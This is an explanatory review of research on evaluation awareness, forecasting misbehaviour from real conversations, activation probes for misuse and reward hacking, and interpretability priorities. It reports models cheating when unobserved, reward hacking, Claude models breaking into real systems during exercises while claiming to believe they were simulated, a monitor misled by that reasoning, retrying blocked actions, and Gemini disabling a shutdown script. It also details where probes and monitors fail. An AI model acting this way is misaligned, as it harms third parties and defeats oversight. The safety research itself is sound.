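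An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from a set of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. According to the system card, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cited in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

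The title states cheema's complaint. The card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the other results. A score of 6 also calls for caution because it is a causal claim based on reading activations, and in the CHIVE experiment such readings did not help to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The 43% may be useful for comparing models, but it does not mean that 43% of the audits would have ended differently if the model had thought they were real.

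One simple way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports doing this with Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, in a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but they suggest that low rates of cheating in recognisable tests may not carry over to real use. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

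OpenAI's models show a similar trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while the two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations. The comparison does not establish that, but it makes the similar scores harder to interpret, because the newer model may owe more of its score to recognising the tests. A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on awareness.

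Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would otherwise respect.

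An intervention supported this explanation. Telling the agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one substantially changed their success rates, in opposite directions. This may also explain why a single line affected Fable 5.2 so much, since the line included the fact that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which was a clue to the objective.

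If Hsu and Arnesen are right, a vector that represents "this is a test" may be the wrong one to suppress. Researchers would instead need to find the model's representation of what the test appears to measure, which is more specific and can differ between scenarios.

### Forecasting from real conversations

Developers can avoid much of the problem by testing a model on real inputs. A network's output depends only on its weights, its input and chance. If a test exactly reproduces a real conversation, including the developer's instructions to the model, the model cannot tell the test from real use. Developers then don't need internal analysis to rule out the possibility that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

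Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use AI graders to count the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast.
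5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their analysis of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 was retrospective. Across these three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

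That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. Even a crude forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. A stricter test compares the simulation with a forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall.

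The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the same assumption in 8 of 11 cases. A developer cannot identify those cases before release, but the simulation can help predict whether a rate will rise or fall. Where rates changed that much, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before, and they cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On changes that both methods covered, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests were right in 7.

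The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment to find the source of such errors. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

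The closed loop is another possible source of error, because the forecasts used conversations containing the previous model's replies and users' reactions to them, not the new model's. This difference affected the forecasts much less than the software did. In early experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the estimates. However, the models were successive versions of one chatbot, and the error could be larger for a model that users treated very differently.

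The researchers also measured how recognisable the simulation was, using GPT-5.2. The table gives the percentage of cases for each measure, with the range across sets of conventional tests.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 98.9–100 |
| Written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.2–26.8 (alignment tests only) |
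| Written reasoning considers how the model is overseen | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.84–76.0 |

The first row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so while working. But it confirms that the simulated conversations contain few clues that they are tests, while the other tests contain many, often something as simple as an exam-style question.

Agents are harder to test in this way, because their next input depends on files, websites and other tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with its coding agent, Codex. Another model, asked to tell real continuations from simulated ones, at first mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose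 to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI has since included forecasts from simulated Codex use in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

Outside researchers do not have such records. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, the public collection that also supplied most of CHIVE's prompts, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations.

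Even with private data, the simulation is a form of sampling, so it will usually miss very rare failures. Ordinary conversations also seldom give a model the chance to delete evidence against itself. A developer who wants to see what the model would do with that chance still has to construct the situation, and the model may recognise it as a test.

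## Reading internals during and after deployment

If a developer cannot test what the shopping agent would do with a chance to misbehave, they can monitor the agent while it works. This is easier than forecasting because the monitor only has to assess the network's current state on real inputs, so nobody has to guess which pages the shop will show or what customers will ask for. If something has gone wrong, investigators have the whole trajectory on record and can use internal analysis to look for the reason.

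### How a live probe works

Probes are well suited to live monitoring because the network computes its activations anyway, so reading them costs very little. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash:

1. Collect prompts with labels that mark them as attacks or as harmless. The harmless ones include security questions that resemble attacks.
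2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations x(j) at every token j in one middle layer.
3. Train the probe to separate the two groups. In the simplest version, each token gets a score w·x(j), where w is a list of learned weights, and the prompt's score is the average over its tokens.
4. Use a separate set of prompts to choose a threshold. In deployment, a prompt that scores above it triggers a safeguard.

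A probe of this kind can only detect behaviour that somebody has thought of and can illustrate with examples.

The rule for combining token scores matters most when inputs are long. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 3 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 1. If the same request sits inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request.

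Taking the highest token score instead solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of causing a false alarm.

An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determine how much each token counts towards the average, but a long prompt can still dilute a heavily weighted token. A token that counts 1,000 times as much as any other makes up half of the total in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 0.1% in a 900,000-token one. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise that computes the weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result.

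### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the behaviour a developer wants to catch, and a probe detects 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million conversations, there are 100 real cases, and the probe finds 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, or 9,999. That is about 111 false alarms for every true one. In general,

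false alarms per true alarm = (1 − p)f / (pd)

where p is how common the behaviour is, f the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate. For equal numbers of true and false alarms, f would have to fall to about 0.009%. A probe with an excellent AUC may be nowhere near this, because AUC does not depend on how common the behaviour is.

One remedy is a cascade, in which a slower and more accurate classifier checks only the conversations that the probe flags, about 1% of the total. If the second classifier also keeps 90% of real cases and 1% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain. If the two classifiers often make the same mistakes, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

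### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on prompts that differed systematically from the training data. They made the long prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones among these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives percentages for the probes and, for comparison, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the prompts as text.

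| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
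| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two probes that average over the whole prompt miss most long attacks. Training on long prompts fixes this but costs 22 times as much. The windowed probe does nearly as well with only short training examples. One probe that relies on the highest scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The windowed probe still missed about three times as many harmful conversations that developed over several turns as short attacks, although its training data included multi-turn examples.

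Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. In their full results, the language model Flash had the lowest overall error, 2.04% against 2.64% for the windowed probe, although in places they describe the best probes as more accurate than the language models. This measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Running the probe first and sending only the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

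The base-rate problem applies here too. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the windowed probe would raise about 77 false alarms for every true one, based on its results on short prompts. The probes also read only the user's input, so they would not detect a harmful action that Gemini took in response to an innocent request. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

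### Probe-based classifiers for Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that also monitors the reply while Claude is writing it, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from every layer and must judge each token before the exchange is complete, although the training labels apply to whole exchanges.

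Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one goes on to ask about weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's error in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. A position that scores 5 then counts about 22,000 times as much as one that scores −5. The probe is therefore barely penalised for treating the opening as harmless, but heavily penalised for a confident false alarm.

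In use, the system keeps a running average m of the token scores s:

m(t) = αs(t) + (1 − α)m(t−1)

With α at 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a single token that scores 8 raises the average from 0 to 4, which is too low to trigger an alarm. If the next token also scores 8, the average rises to 6 and triggers the alarm.

The probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests to be refused. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that applied a text classifier to every exchange. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat it,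 testers found one serious vulnerability, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation.

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals can be mistaken if harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused 90% of the harmful ones, a million requests would produce 90 correct refusals and 410 mistaken ones.

These experiments also provide evidence that activations add something to a reading of the transcript. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the text classifier's. But Oldfield and colleagues found that activations from a replay were almost as useful as the originals, so the benefit may come from having another model process the text, not from information that exists only in the original run. Cunningham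 and colleagues cut these exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the comparison does not cover inputs as long as those on which the simpler Gemini probes failed.

### Detecting reward hacking

The Gemini and Claude probes screen for misuse by people. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies probes to the model's own misconduct. Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key.

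The training data were simple, artificial examples of code. The researchers found a direction by taking the difference between average activations, the same method that produces many steering vectors. To check what the direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

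Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond this training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning. Moving from artificial snippets to real agents' work is a large distribution shift, so this is a harder test than held-out examples of the same kind. However, the passages also show that the direction responds to descriptions of cheating. An agent reviewing somebody else's code for cheating might activate it too, and the signal alone does not establish that a model "knows" it is cheating in any stronger sense.

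False alarms are less of a problem here because reward hacking is common. Goodfire found it in 50 to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three sets of agent tasks. If half of all runs contain reward hacking, a probe that detects 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise one false alarm for every 90 correct ones. But even a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. Goodfire also defines reward hacking broadly, with examples that include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution.

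Goodfire proposes using the probes during training to pause runs and to find tasks that are impossible or badly designed. The probes' results would then affect which tasks the model learns from next.

### What Claude believed during four break-ins

Researchers who explain an action afterwards know the inputs, but they still have to work out what caused the action. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

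In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdraws that judgement because the judgement relied on what Claude said it believed.

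The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from its tools, without the rest of the transcript. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the IT company noze's summary of the assessment, reports that these copies judged the results to come from real systems in 79% of cases. During the incident, the model had recognised this in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic considers this evidence of biased reasoning, but part of the gap may exist because the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access.

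The investigators also edited the evidence at chosen points in the transcript and reran the model from there. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real, signs that the situation was real should have made it less likely to attack. Clearer signs made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

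The internal evidence contributed little by comparison. Anthropic says that interpretability "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state. The internal evidence also weakly suggested that a second model, an unreleased research system, had rationalised what it found in order to continue. According to noze, Anthropic trusts written reasoning more than interpretability.

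This evidence does not establish that a hidden belief caused the attack, and the CHIVE results call for caution about any causal claim based on reading activations. The runs also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and directions in a model's activations can reverse over much shorter interactions. The reruns are better causal evidence because they changed something and measured the effect. They suggest that the stated belief in a simulation had limited influence on the attack, although the edits may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed.

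Reruns can also correct an explanation that looks obvious from the transcript. The research system eventually realised that its target was real and stopped immediately, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so this realisation was not a dependable safeguard. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

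Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Whether monitors would have stopped the attacks

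Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded incidents. One that reads written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated the claim that the environment was simulated as true. noze reports that this monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50% when investigators left only the actions and their results. Written reasoning can therefore make a transcript less informative, which is an argument for monitoring activations. In this case, however, removing the reasoning greatly improved detection without any internal analysis.

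The cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic supplies with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic has studied in detail, but they were not running because developers normally turn such safeguards off in these exercises. Recordings are a fair test of a monitor that ends a run at its first alarm, since everything before the alarm would have happened anyway, but they are less reliable if the monitor blocks one action and lets the agent continue, because the block changes the agent's next input. When the investigators blocked an action by Mythos 5 and let it continue, it tried other versions of that action.

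Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. In a later simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

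### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved interpretability researchers away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards uses like these. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. The team considers nearly complete reverse-engineering still far out of reach, and noticed that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete knowledge of a network.

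They had also found it hard to tell whether they were making progress. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but could not say how accurate the reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. They learned more by trying the tools on tasks with measurable results, such as detecting harmful prompts. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends choosing such tasks as stand-ins for a definite safety goal. His example is the attempt to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

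The team applies the same standard to methods that don't use internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they added a statement that shutdown did, the model always complied, and they saw no need to examine its activations.

Anthropic's change came a year later and had more to do with demand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that incidents like the break-ins have created a need to investigate what a model was "thinking". Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems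 this way. As transcripts become less informative, it becomes easier for activation monitors to outperform transcript monitoring. The team still does basic research into how models think and generalise.

Critics of the change argue that people who make major discoveries rarely know in advance how those discoveries will be useful, and that Darwin could not have named the applications of evolution before working out the theory. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies because they enjoy it.

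The older programme may also have been closer to success than it appeared. Many researchers believed that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons because they have more concepts than neurons, and they built sparse autoencoders to separate them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for this belief. Almost no neurons had a clear meaning in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after later improvements in network design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The percentage also counts only neurons that people can describe, and those descriptions may not predict what the network will do.

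In one early application, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in open-weight language models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without training a probe. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a developer who already has such examples should probably train a probe. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. Selecting neurons is more promising for behaviour that nobody has seen yet, because there are no examples to label.
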